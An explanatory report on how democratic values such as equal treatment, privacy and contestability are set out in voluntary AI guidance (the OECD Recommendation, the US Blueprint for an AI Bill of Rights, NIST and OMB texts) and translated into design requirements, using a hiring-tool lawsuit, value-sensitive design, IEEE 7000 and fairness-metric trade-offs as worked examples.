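# Democratic Values in AI Design and Voluntary Government Standards

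## What are democratic values in AI, and what is a voluntary standard?

In AI policy, democratic values are the rights and procedures that governments ask the makers and users of AI systems to respect. The usual ones are equal treatment, privacy, free expression, accountability and a way to contest decisions. Since 2019, governments and international bodies have set them out in principles, risk frameworks, standards and memos. Most of these texts are voluntary. Ignoring a voluntary one is not itself illegal, though a company may still break another law through what its system does to people.

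### A tool that ranks job applicants

An employer that receives two thousand applications for one job may use software to rank them, so that recruiters can read from the top. Workday, an American company, sells employers features of this general kind. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), a report based on court filings, describes one that compares a résumé with the job posting, another that measures how well an application fits the vacancy, and a third that points recruiters to past applicants. Job applicants are suing Workday in a federal court in California (*Mobley v. Workday*), alleging discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. The court has not ruled on whether the software discriminated. In March 2027 it will hear arguments on whether the applicants may sue as a group.

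Equal treatment, the value most plainly at stake, means that two people with the same record should have the same chance, whatever their race or sex. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested this on fourteen large language models (LLMs), which learn from very large amounts of text and write answers to requests. They gave each model 24,024 pairs of invented candidates, identical except for a distinctively Black or distinctively White name, and asked for a yes or no to a phone interview. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, treated both candidates alike in about 94% of pairs. In the rest, it preferred the White name 953 times and the Black name 443 times, a gap of 2.12 percentage points over all pairs. None of the thirteen later models significantly favoured White names, and seven clearly favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. Gao and colleagues point out that favouring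 either group violates equal treatment.

Those experiments put general-purpose models in the role of a hiring manager, so they are not evidence about Workday's product. Gaps this small are also hard to measure. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of hiring systems, notes that a model's answers shift with the wording of the request, and cites work in which the order of the candidates mattered about as much as their demographic group. It also cites several other audits that did find racial and gender disparities, but calls the evidence from India thinner and mixed. A tool can also fail applicants from every group. Castleman (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, found that many models do not consistently pick the better-qualified candidate.

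Privacy is relevant because the software uses personal data, and a feature that brings back past applicants uses old data for a new purpose. Privacy can also conflict with equal treatment, because if an employer collects as little as possible about its applicants, it may be impossible to check whether it treats them equally. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data the plaintiffs had obtained did not include anyone's age.

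Explanation is another democratic value. Workday told the court that applicants reported the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. The company offered this as an argument against the suit, but it also means that rejected applicants cannot tell from the result whether software ranked them.

An appeal needs a person with the power to reconsider the decision. Workday describes itself as "a software vendor that made none of the decisions" in dispute, and says that recruiters and managers at each employer decide whom to reject. Hale (2026) reported in *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening* that one plaintiff alleges the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before any employer considered him. Workday's account implies that he should take his complaint to each employer separately, but if his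 allegation is true, nobody at those employers made a decision he could appeal.

### How the official texts use the phrase

Two prominent official texts speak of democratic values, and neither defines them. Both offer lists.

The earlier text is the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body with 38 member countries. The Recommendation calls on "AI actors", meaning anyone with an active part in building or running a system, to respect "the rule of law, human rights, democratic and human-centred values". Its examples include equality, privacy, freedom, dignity, diversity, social justice and internationally recognised labour rights. Because the sentence groups several kinds of values together, a reader cannot tell which of the examples are the democratic ones.

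The other text is the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), a white paper from President Biden's science advisers with five principles for automated systems. The office wanted systems to be "aligned with democratic values" and to protect civil rights, civil liberties and privacy. That wording implies that democratic values include something beyond those rights, but the office never says what. At the launch, a senior official spoke of "core democratic values" and named privacy, freedom from discrimination and basic dignity, according to The Week's *White House releases AI Bill of Rights to hold tech companies accountable*. In practice, then, the phrase means much the same thing as the rights.

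The OECD tells the people who build and operate AI what they should do. The White House office first addresses the people affected by AI ("You should not face discrimination by algorithms"), then its designers. Their lists also differ slightly. The Blueprint covers voting and excessive punishment, which the OECD does not mention, while the OECD includes labour rights.

For a rejected job applicant, the most important difference is in how the two handle appeals. The OECD asks for information that would let people "challenge" an output that harms them and, in general terms, for human oversight, but it does not say that anybody must hear the challenge. The White House office asks for such information and also for "timely human consideration and remedy" for people who want to contest a decision.

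The two lists share a core of equal treatment, privacy, free expression, accountability and some way to contest a decision, and that core is the most useful meaning to give the term. Neither text calls for a public vote on how a system should work. The closest provision is the White House office's request that developers consult "diverse communities, stakeholders, and domain experts".

### Outcomes, procedures and two kinds of right

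Some democratic values, such as equal treatment, privacy and free expression, concern what happens to people. An auditor can look for them in a tool's results, such as whom it ranks highly and what data it keeps. Other values are procedural and concern who decides, who answers for the decision and who can object to it. Explanation is mostly procedural, since people can object to little without knowing the reasons for a decision.

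A system can do well on outcomes and badly on procedure, or the reverse. A ranking tool might treat men and women alike while nobody at the employer can explain why it ranked a particular woman last. Another employer might answer every appeal within a day but use a tool that marks down older applicants, most of whom never appeal. Outcomes and procedure also take different evidence to assess. One rejection provides almost no evidence about equal treatment, which is why Gao and colleagues needed thousands of pairs, but one applicant's file is enough to show whether that applicant got notice, reasons and a reply from a person.

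In *Mobley* the plaintiffs complain of an outcome, while much of Workday's answer is about procedure, namely that somebody else made the decisions. The official texts do not settle that argument. Under the OECD's accountability principle, AI actors answer for their systems "based on their roles, the context", which leaves open how a vendor and an employer should divide the responsibility. The White House office asks that people be told which individual or organisation is responsible for a system. This would give an applicant someone to contact, but would not necessarily establish whom they could sue.

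American usage also separates civil rights from civil liberties. Civil rights are legal protections against discrimination, for example in hiring, housing, credit and voting, and they apply to many private employers and landlords as well as to the state. A biased ranking tool therefore raises a civil rights question. Civil liberties are freedoms that the state must not infringe, such as free speech and freedom from unlawful surveillance, so they are at issue when police use facial recognition to track protesters. The Blueprint covers both, in the public and private sectors. ReNika Moore of the American Civil Liberties Union welcomed that broad scope. Moore compared the Blueprint with the Constitution's Bill of Rights, which protects people from the government, and said that people now need similar protection from faulty and discriminatory AI.

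Civil rights law binds employers whether or not they have read any guidance on AI. For example, the age claim in *Mobley* rests on the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, a federal statute. The White House office warned that an organisation could adopt all of the office's principles and still fail to comply with existing law.

### Whom each document binds

A guidance document is an official text that recommends conduct but creates no legal duty. A voluntary standard is an agreed set of practices that an organisation may adopt but is not legally required to. Officials use the word "standard" loosely. For example, the OECD calls its Recommendation "the first intergovernmental standard on AI", although it consists of principles and policy advice, with no detailed practices that an inspector could check.

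The Blueprint is a white paper whose legal disclaimer describes it as "non-binding" and says it "does not constitute U.S. government policy". Federal agencies and companies alike were free to ignore it. It gives rejected applicants no right they could enforce, and employers that followed it no legal defence.

A *risk framework* gives an organisation a method for finding and managing what could go wrong. The main American one is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. It too is voluntary. Its text can change with the government. In July 2025 the Trump administration told NIST to remove the references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, and NIST has been preparing a revised version.

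Companies, public officials and other experts usually agree on *technical standards* in committees at bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. The OECD urges governments to promote standards that are "multi-stakeholder, consensus-driven" and global. A company must meet a standard when it signs a contract requiring it to, or when a legislature writes the standard into law.

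An *intergovernmental recommendation* is a political commitment by governments. OECD Recommendations, unlike OECD Decisions, are not legally binding on member countries, but the OECD expects governments that adhere to one to "do their best" to implement it. The AI Recommendation also calls on companies to act, but it does not commit them to do so.

In a *company commitment*, the firms make the promises. Seven AI companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House in July 2023, and eight more followed that September. The administration called these commitments "an important bridge to government action" in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (White House, 2023). Three years later, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the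 Trump administration's name for AI. President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord mentions possible future laws only vaguely. It provides for internal controls, outside evaluators and board oversight, so it bears more on accountability than on equal treatment or privacy, and it creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

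A *memo to agencies* is binding, but only inside the government. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the part of the White House that oversees how agencies spend and operate, addressed *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) to the heads of federal departments. Although it came from the Trump administration, the memo still requires agencies to safeguard civil rights, civil liberties and privacy, a trio the Blueprint also named. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025), a law review article that treats the Biden and Trump memos together, calls such memos "intermediate instruments" because they turn high-level principles into structures and procedures that officials can act on.

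Such a memo can reach companies indirectly. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), known as M-26-04, sets out how agencies should apply two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", to the LLMs they buy. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to revise their purchasing policies, and the principles apply to suppliers through contract clauses, according to Mondaq's *White House Imposes Transparency Requirements on Contractors*. The principles do not bind firms that sell only to private employers.

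| Date | What happened | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | The OECD adopts its Recommendation on AI | Adhering governments, politically only |
| October 2022 | The White House publishes the Blueprint | Nobody |
| January 2023 | NIST issues the AI RMF | Nobody |
| July 2023 | Seven companies make commitments to the Biden White House | The companies, by their word |
| April 2025 | OMB issues its memo on federal use of AI | Federal agencies |
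| July 2025 | President Trump signs the order behind the Unbiased AI Principles | Federal agencies |
| December 2025 | OMB issues M-26-04 | Federal agencies, and their suppliers by contract |
| September 2026 | Six companies sign the White House accord | The companies, by their word |

As of December 2026, M-26-04 is in force. It lapses in December 2027 unless OMB extends it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles*.

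### Vagueness and uneven practice

One of critics' two main complaints about these documents is that they are too vague to follow. The White House office wrote that people should be able to opt out of an automated system "where appropriate", and that what is appropriate depends on "reasonable expectations in a given context". An engineer building a ranking tool cannot tell from this whether applicants get an opt-out button. The OECD's text has similar qualifiers, such as "appropriate to the context" and "where feasible and useful". Both bodies chose general wording on purpose. The OECD wanted principles "flexible enough to stand the test of time", and the White House office expected that particular sectors would need their own guidance and published a companion handbook with more concrete steps. It remains to be shown whether anyone can turn the general wording into a design requirement,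 a property specific enough for an engineer to build and test.

The other complaint is that organisations follow the documents unevenly, because little happens to those that ignore them. The Blueprint came with no specific enforcement actions, as The Columbian's *White House unveils artificial intelligence Bill of Rights* noted. *Opportunities and blind spots in the White House's blueprint*, from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, doubted that companies which profit from the opacity of AI would police themselves and faulted the lack of mandatory provisions. Making the rules binding may not solve the problem. M-26-04 binds agencies, yet Hickok (2026) objected in *Lawfare* that it lets vendors evaluate themselves and applies only weak scrutiny to existing contracts.

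The complaint that a standard is vague and the complaint that it is unevenly practiced need separate evidence, because people can leave a precise text unread or sincerely follow a vague one in many different ways. But vagueness makes uneven practice harder to detect. An employer that offers applicants no opt-out can always reply that an opt-out was not appropriate in its case.

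## How can a value be built into an AI system?

Values such as privacy and equal treatment are too general to program into software directly. Somebody first has to decide what the value requires of a particular system, and then describe a feature or a test result that would meet that requirement. Philosophers and computer scientists have worked on methods for this since the 1980s, and one of them is now an international standard.

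### From value to norm to requirement

Ibo van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, describes three levels. Values are at the top and are the most general statements of what is good. Norms are below them and state what respecting a value means in a given setting. Design requirements are at the bottom. Chicken farming was one of van de Poel's early examples, according to Delft Design for Values (2018). The value of animal welfare leads to the norm that hens should have enough living space, which leads to a minimum floor area per hen that an inspector can measure.

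IoF2020's *How do we integrate these values in our solution?*, a guide from a European project on farming technology, moves from autonomy to norms to requirements in the same way. One norm is not to steer users' decisions. The requirements are that the system always shows the available options, gives information about them and sets out their pros and cons. These translations do not follow by logic, so another team could sincerely start from autonomy and build something else. The hierarchy therefore cannot prove a design right, but it shows where two teams diverge. A critic can also start from the requirements and ask what each one is for.

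Much of the design depends on what designers first decide the value means. Van de Poel distinguishes three conceptions of privacy and imagines a health app built on each. If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little data as possible, store it anonymously where it can, and delete it after some time. If privacy means control, the app needs screens on which users decide who sees what, and a database that records their decisions. The third conception is *contextual integrity*, the idea that information should flow only where the norms of its setting allow. Most people are happy for their doctor, but not their employer, to see their medical data. Designers who take this view have to establish such norms beforehand and build the app to regulate data flows accordingly.

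The same choice comes up with the hiring feature that points recruiters to past applicants. On the secrecy view, the employer should probably have deleted the old applications. On the control view, it should ask people whether they want to be considered again. On the third view, the feature respects privacy if someone who applied for an accounting job two years ago would expect the same employer to look at that application for another post, and many people probably would. When an official text calls for privacy without specifying one of these views, the designer chooses.

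### Value-sensitive design and IEEE 7000

Van de Poel's hierarchy organises values that a team has already identified. Value-sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and colleagues began to develop in the 1980s, is more concerned with identifying them. Designers alternate between analysing what the values at stake mean, asking and observing the people affected, and examining how particular features support or hinder each value. Friedman distinguishes direct stakeholders, who use a system, from indirect stakeholders, who are affected by it without using it. For a tool that ranks job applicants, the recruiter is a direct stakeholder and the applicant is mostly an indirect one, although the applicant has more to lose.

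One simple technique is to leave out any feature that some stakeholders strongly oppose and normally include those that nearly everyone wants. Another is to survey people. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) asked people to choose, from thirteen values in this tradition, up to five that mattered most for particular topics in the standing instructions that companies give chatbots. But as Van de Poel points out, asking people is not enough. Some people think it important to treat others differently because of their race or gender, and that does not make discrimination a moral value. Designers also need reasons for a value, preferably ones they have debated with the people concerned.

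In *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*, Spiekermann and Winkler (2022) credit value-sensitive design with more than 200 case studies but complain that it never became a process that a company could follow consistently. IEEE 7000, a technical standard written by the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, is meant to be that process. It is free to download (IEEE, 2021).

The process begins with a team and a broad group of stakeholders imagining the system in use at scale. They ask what it would help or harm, how it would affect people's character over time, and which principles the team considers too important to lose. The answers form long lists; for a telemedicine start-up in Vienna, students found 63 values the platform could promote and 54 ways it could violate a value. The team then groups the results under core values, uses law and philosophy to fill gaps, and has executives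 and stakeholder representatives rank the groups.

Next, the team turns each aspect of a core value into what the standard calls an *ethical value requirement*. For informed consent, which is one aspect of privacy, the requirement might be that users can consent easily, using information that is instantly accessible and that a layperson can understand. The team can add a number, such as the share of test users who must understand the text, and engineers then derive technical requirements from the requirement. Some requirements don't involve code, such as hiring enough staff to answer when a shop's app lets customers call for help.

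Spiekermann and Winkler also warn against starting from official lists of values. Students in Vienna studied an app that would track older customers inside a fashion shop. A group that had read a list of values named privacy as the main issue. Another group skipped the list, visited the shop and talked to customers, who cared most about getting help, and less about privacy if they got help in return. Because the second group both skipped the list and visited the shop, it is unclear which of the two caused the difference. Official texts still act as a minimum later in the process, because the organisation has to consider laws and existing guidelines when it ranks the values, and this could move privacy up again.

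Spiekermann was vice-chair of the group that wrote the standard. The case studies count the values that people identified, so they are not evidence that finished products treat anyone better. The front matter of the international edition, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), describes the use of IEEE standards as "wholly voluntary" and warns that following one does not amount to complying with the law.

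A method also needs someone with the authority to act on its results. *Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work* (Wong, 2025) describes Francine, who worked at a large software company and learned that a client was involved in harming migrant families. She and a colleague drafted a letter objecting to work for that client. A senior executive basically replied "do your job", and management hired a contractor to help the client instead. Wong argues that many such problems are social and organisational, and that better tools for individual designers do not solve them. IEEE 7000 recommends commitment from the top of the organisation, but a company without that commitment is unlikely to adopt the standard.

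### Is the value in the tool or in its use?

All of these methods assume that a value can be built into a product. An old objection is that tools are neutral and only their uses are good or bad, since the same knife can peel an orange or kill someone. The philosopher Joseph Pitt has made the most thorough case for this view, which Miller reconstructs in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* Pitt argues that if a value were in an object in any interesting sense, people should be able to find it there, and they cannot. The blueprint of a bridge contains heights and depths, but none of those numbers is a value. People also see different things in the same object. A university president may see prestige in the football stadium, while a player sees a way to a professional career.

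Pitt chose a bridge as his example because a famous argument for the opposing view is about bridges. In *Do Artifacts have Politics?*, Winner claimed that Robert Moses, who ran public works in New York for decades, had some two hundred overpasses on Long Island built too low for buses. This would have made it harder for poor and Black New Yorkers, who were more likely to depend on buses, to reach the beaches. If Winner is right, the bridges continued to have a discriminatory effect long after Moses made the decision, whatever the people who drove under them intended.

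The history is doubtful, though. Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, traced the story to two interviews in a biography of Moses and found no earlier source for the alleged motive. Nearly all American parkways were closed to buses, and people could reach the beaches by other roads. On this account, a traffic rule kept the buses out, so higher bridges would have made no difference.

In reply to Pitt, van de Poel and Peter Kroes use the example of a sea dike, and their argument does not depend on Moses. A dike's function is to protect people from floods, which can hardly be separated from the value of safety. A knife's function is to cut, and one can describe cutting without saying what it is good for. For van de Poel, an object embodies a value if its designers made it for that value and if, because of this, proper use helps bring the value about. A badly designed pacemaker fails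 the second condition, even if its makers had good intentions. A bread knife does not embody killing, because nobody designed it for that.

This seems a good answer to Pitt. If a value in an object is a relation between the object's purpose and the way it works, nobody should expect to see it in a blueprint. Miller adds that some physical features are hard to explain in any other way, such as the high bars that divide a city bench into seats and stop homeless people from sleeping on it.

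Van de Poel's account is weaker on harm that nobody intended. Under his conditions, a ranking tool that accidentally marks down older applicants does not embody age discrimination. He can say only that it fails to embody equal treatment and that its designers must change it once the pattern is clear. Klenk (2020) instead considers which actions an object makes more likely. That test is easier to apply to a hiring tool, because an auditor can measure results but can seldom establish intentions.

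Pitt's side is still right that use matters. Two employers may buy the same ranking software, and one reads every application while the other rejects everyone below the top fifty. The vendor controls only part of this, for example by deciding whether to offer automatic rejection. Requirements for an AI system therefore have to cover instructions and working practices as well as code. The work also continues after launch. Umbrello and van de Poel (2021) argue that AI calls for a modified form of value-sensitive design. One reason to think so is that a system that keeps learning can lose a property it had when its designers tested it.

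### One hiring tool and four measures of fairness

Even turning the norm of equal treatment into a requirement is difficult. Suppose a tool screens 100 applicants from each of two groups, and someone knows which applicants are qualified.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 20 |
| Qualified people selected | 40 | 16 |
| Unqualified people selected | 10 | 4 |
| Precision (share of selected people who are qualified) | 40/50 = 80% | 16/20 = 80% |
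| Miss rate (share of qualified people rejected) | 10/50 = 20% | 4/20 = 20% |
| False-positive rate (share of unqualified people selected) | 10/50 = 20% | 4/80 = 5% |
| Selection rate (share of all applicants selected) | 50/100 = 50% | 20/100 = 20% |

Precision and the miss rate are the same for both groups, but an unqualified person in group A is four times as likely to be selected as one in group B. The selection rates also differ widely. The *selection-rate ratio*, one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group, is 20/50, or 0.4.

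That is well below the threshold in the American four-fifths rule, which is a rule of thumb. Under guidelines that four federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio under 0.8 generally counts as evidence that a hiring procedure has an adverse impact on the group. In a small sample, a low ratio may be due to chance, and an employer can defend a low ratio by showing that the procedure is related to the job. In April 2025 an executive order told federal agencies to give cases of this type low priority, though applicants can still bring their own cases.

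An engineer might hope to equalise all four measures by adjusting the tool. Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017) why this fails. If *p* is the share of a group that is qualified, then

false-positive rate = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × (1 − miss rate).

For group A this gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20, and for group B it gives 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05. The last two factors are the same because both groups have the same precision and miss rate. So the false-positive rates must differ whenever *p* does, unless the tool makes no false selections or selects no qualified people.

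Chouldechova was writing about COMPAS, software that American courts used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the software had rated Black people as higher-risk nearly twice as often as white people. Its developer replied that the ratings were about equally accurate for both groups. Both sides had a point, because recorded reoffending rates differed between the groups. Under those conditions, an imperfect tool that is equally precise for both groups cannot also have the same false positive and false negative rates for both.

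Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result for tools that give scores, in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They considered three conditions. The first is calibration: among people in either group with a score of 0.8, for example, 80% are qualified. The second is that qualified people have the same average score in both groups, and the third is the same condition for unqualified people. All three can hold only if the groups have the same share of qualified people or the tool predicts perfectly.

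Calibrated scores in a group must average *p*, the share of its members who are qualified. If *y* is the average score of the qualified members and *x* is the average score of the unqualified members, then *py* + (1 − *p*)*x* = *p*, which rearranges to *x* = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × (1 − *y*). If two groups have the same *y* but different *p*, they can have the same *x* only when *y* is 1 and *x* is 0, which means the tool is certain and correct about everyone.

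Any repair to the hiring tool has a drawback. If the employer raises group B's false-positive rate to 20% to match group A's, the tool selects 16 unqualified people from group B along with the 16 qualified ones. Precision for group B falls to 50%, and the selection-rate ratio is still only 0.64. To reach 0.8 without changing group A, the tool would have to select 40 people from group B, where only 20 are qualified. Keeping group B's original selections and selecting only 25 people from group A would also reach 0.8, but at least half of group A's qualified applicants would be rejected. A 1991 federal statute also limits the options by forbidding employers to use different cut-off scores by race or sex on employment tests.

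Each measure corresponds to a different norm. Equal precision means that selection is equally good evidence of ability in both groups, which matters to the employer and to new recruits whose colleagues might doubt them. Equal miss rates give qualified people in either group the same chance of selection, which is close to what many people mean by equal opportunity. False positives matter far more in court, where they can mean jail for someone who would not have reoffended, than in hiring, where they mean an interview that someone did not merit.

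The selection rate is the only one of the four measures that does not depend on who counts as "qualified". If that label comes from past managers who underrated people in group B, the other three measures reproduce the managers' mistakes. A designer who trusts the label has good reason to equalise miss rates, while one who distrusts it has reason to watch selection rates. Mathematics cannot determine which measure to use, so the designer has to make a value judgement.

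Van de Poel lists several ways to handle such conflicts. Designers can weigh the values on a common scale, set a minimum for each, specify a value differently, or look for a new design that avoids the conflict. The four-fifths rule sets such a minimum. A new design might use a better test of ability, which would reduce both kinds of error. But even a perfect tool would select 50 people from group A and 20 from group B, and the ratio would stay at 0.4. To raise the ratio, the employer would have to attract more qualified applicants from group B.

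### Where values enter a large language model

Values enter an LLM at several points, which different people control. The designer of a simple screening tool can choose a measure and adjust the tool until it passes, but an LLM has no single place to do this.

A value can first be built in through the *training data*. An LLM learns by predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection, and it picks up both grammar and associations, such as those between names and occupations. Developers influence what it learns by choosing sources and deciding what to remove. In *Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future*, Catapang (2026) argues that text from the web overrepresents English and Western culture, and that later corrections are costly and often incomplete, but does not test the claim. Training data also affects privacy, because it is easier to leave personal details out of the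 collection than to remove them from a trained model.

A value can also enter through *human ratings*. In the usual method, people compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers train a second model to predict those choices, then adjust the LLM so that its answers score higher with the second model. If raters tend to prefer answers that treat a career gap as a warning sign, the LLM becomes more likely to treat it as one. This can happen even if nobody has written down a norm about career gaps. A critic then has to work up van de Poel's hierarchy, from the model's behaviour to a guess at the values behind it.

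*Written principles* make at least some of the values explicit. Anthropic uses a document it calls a constitution to train its model Claude. The version published in January 2026 mostly explains the reasons for the behaviour the company wants and relies on the model's judgement, but it also includes a short list of absolute prohibitions. It lists privacy, fairness and the rule of law among the many things Claude should weigh. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, which the company has revised several times since 2024, contains more specific rules, with worked examples. It also sets up a "chain of command", in which OpenAI's rules limit what other developers can instruct the model to do, and developers' instructions limit what users can. The companies write these documents themselves, sometimes after consulting the public.

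Both documents consist mainly of values and norms. Training an AI system on them makes the desired behaviour more likely but does not guarantee it, so someone still has to turn a sentence about fairness, for example, into a test with a pass mark.

A company that builds a product on an LLM can add a *system prompt*, standing instructions that the model receives before the user's request. An employer could use one to tell a model to ignore applicants' names. In *Prompt Governance?*, Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026) reviewed 287 papers on such instructions and found mixed evidence. Stating a value explicitly reduced unsafe answers or bias in some studies, but system prompts introduced or worsened bias in others. Several studies suggest that models follow values from their training, such as helpfulness, more reliably than user-defined values. The choice between "must" and "should" in a prompt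 can also affect the response.

This is a problem for governments, because a prompt is the only part of an LLM that an official can simply read. The executive order behind the Unbiased AI Principles and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI both treat system prompts as something to disclose or inspect. Neumann and colleagues warn that this may give a "false sense of control". A prompt that tells a model to treat all applicants equally is good evidence of its author's intent, but it does not show that the model complies. Political neutrality is even harder to test.

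*Filters* are separate programs that check a request or an answer and block it if it seems harmful. The value lies largely in the threshold for blocking. A strict filter for abusive language catches more abuse, but it also blocks more legitimate speech, including messages from people who quote an insult to complain about it. Chouldechova's formula also applies to filters. If abuse is more common in one group's messages than in another's, a filter with the same precision and miss rate for both groups will block their innocent messages at different rates. Filters are fairly easy to examine, since a developer can switch one off and see what changes.

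A test of the finished product, like the one Gao and colleagues ran with applicants' names, measures the combined effect of all these stages, so it does not by itself show which stage produced a preference. An employer who finds a preference can rewrite the system prompt in an afternoon and run the test again. If the preference remains, only someone who can retrain the model can do much about it.

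## What did the US Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights ask of designers?

The Blueprint's five principles take up three pages. In the technical companion that follows, which runs to about forty pages, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy set out what designers should do, test and report under each principle. In van de Poel's terms, the principles are mostly values and norms, and the office tried to translate them into design requirements in the companion.

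### From a magazine article to a white paper

The project began in October 2021, when *Wired* published *Americans Need a Bill of Rights for an AI-Powered World* by Eric Lander, President Biden's science adviser, and Alondra Nelson, a deputy director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Lander and Nelson (2021) called for a new bill of rights to guard against powerful technologies. They suggested rights to know when AI influences a decision about one's civil rights, to be free from AI that nobody has carefully audited, to be free from pervasive surveillance, and to have recourse when an algorithm does harm. To enforce these rights, they suggested that the government could refuse to buy products that violated them, require its contractors to use products that respected them, or adopt new laws.

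On the same day, the office asked the public for information about biometrics, technologies that identify people or infer things about them from their faces, voices or movements. It received 130 responses, including from facial recognition companies, police chiefs, civil rights groups and the hiring software company HireVue. More than 300 people took part in two listening sessions. The office also held private meetings with companies and advocates, and co-hosted six panel discussions. Speakers on the panel about AI and democratic values called for value-sensitive design. More than 30 federal agencies and departments worked on the issues, according to *Remarks of Dr. Alondra Nelson at the White House Gathering on Technology* (Nelson, 2022), the speech that launched the Blueprint on 4 October 2022.

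The office kept all four suggested rights in some form, and added a right to opt out and much more about personal data. It left the ideas for enforcement out of the principles. The CHRO Association's *White House Issues Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, written for human resources executives at large companies, pointed out that a "blueprint" for a bill of rights was a step back from the original plan.

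### Which systems it covers

The Blueprint covers systems that are automated and could "meaningfully impact" the public's rights, opportunities, or access to critical resources or services.

The first part is very broad. An automated system is any software or process that uses computation to, among other things, make decisions or help people make them. It doesn't have to use machine learning, so a spreadsheet formula that sorts applicants by exam grade would count. The office left out web hosting, data storage and other infrastructure that doesn't influence decisions.

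The second part limits the scope to systems that affect civil rights, civil liberties and privacy, equal opportunities in areas such as housing and employment, or services such as healthcare and government benefits. An appendix lists examples, including ankle monitors, plagiarism detectors and hiring algorithms. A tool that ranks job applicants clearly qualifies, even if a recruiter makes every final decision, because helping with a decision is enough. Workday's argument that it made none of the disputed decisions would not exempt its software.

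The office did not define "meaningfully", but its examples suggest a low threshold. One example is software that chose who saw job advertisements. It made no formal decision about anyone, but it showed supermarket cashier jobs overwhelmingly to women. However, the office wanted designers to put effort into protection in proportion to the possible harm.

### What designers should do and what they should be able to show

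The White House's companion document, *From Principles to Practice*, has three sections for each principle: why it matters, what people should expect of automated systems, and examples from existing law and practice. The sections on expectations are the most useful to a designer.

The first principle is that systems should be *safe and effective*. Its clearest expectation is that a new system should work at least as well as the procedure it replaces, both before release and for as long as it is in use. The White House's *Safe and Effective Systems* asks designers to measure how well the existing procedure works, which often means measuring how well people do the task. If the new system performs worse, the organisation should consider not using it. Because the standard is relative rather than a fixed number, it is easier to meet when the existing procedure is poor, such as when a tool replaces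 careless recruiters.

To show that they have followed this principle, designers should report the results of the comparison and the system's error rates, overall and for each demographic group. They should also write down why each kind of data is relevant to the task, and a historical link with the outcome is not enough by itself. Researchers, journalists and auditors should be able to examine the system, and the company should not be able to withdraw their access without good reason. In one of the office's examples, an independent study found that a model used by hundreds of hospitals to predict sepsis performed worse than its designer had claimed.

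To address *algorithmic discrimination*, the office wanted systems tested for disparities before and after release. The White House's *Algorithmic Discrimination Protections* calls for "a broad set of measures", including performance by group, parity between groups and calibration. The office did not ask designers to equalise all of these measures across groups, which Chouldechova and Kleinberg et al. showed is usually impossible. If a system in use disfavours a group, the organisation should record the disparity and why it continues to use the system. These records go into an *algorithmic impact assessment*, along with the test results, any repairs and the names of those responsible for them. The office set no threshold like the four-fifths rule, so an organisation can report a large gap, defend it and still follow the companion.

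The Blueprint also asks designers to look for proxies, which are data that indirectly reveal a characteristic such as race or sex. It gives the example of a hiring tool that learned from a mostly male workforce and marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Designers should test whether each attribute correlates with demographic characteristics and remove those that act as proxies. If they cannot remove one, they should at least limit its weight and watch the results.

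For *data privacy*, the office in effect adopted all three of van de Poel's conceptions. Designers should collect only strictly necessary data and delete it as soon as possible (secrecy), let people see, correct and withdraw their data (control), and reassess the risks before using data in a new setting (contextual integrity). The most concrete expectation in the White House's *Data Privacy* is a written timetable for deletion, with reasons. Consent should lapse if the purpose changes, a time limit passes or another organisation receives the data. Anyone who asks should get a report on what data the organisation holds about them, how it uses the data and who has access. When people withdraw consent, the organisation should also remove their data from any machine learning model built with it, which is harder to do.

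The White House's *Notice and Explanation* calls for a notice that names both the organisation that designed each component and the one using the system. An explanation should come with the decision or soon afterwards and reflect the factors that actually led to it. Designers would show that they had met these expectations by testing whether people could find, read and act on the notice, and by assessing whether the explanations were accurate. Federal law had already set a precedent by requiring lenders to give reasons for refusing credit in certain circumstances. In May 2022, the federal consumer finance regulator said that using a complex algorithm did not excuse lenders from this requirement.

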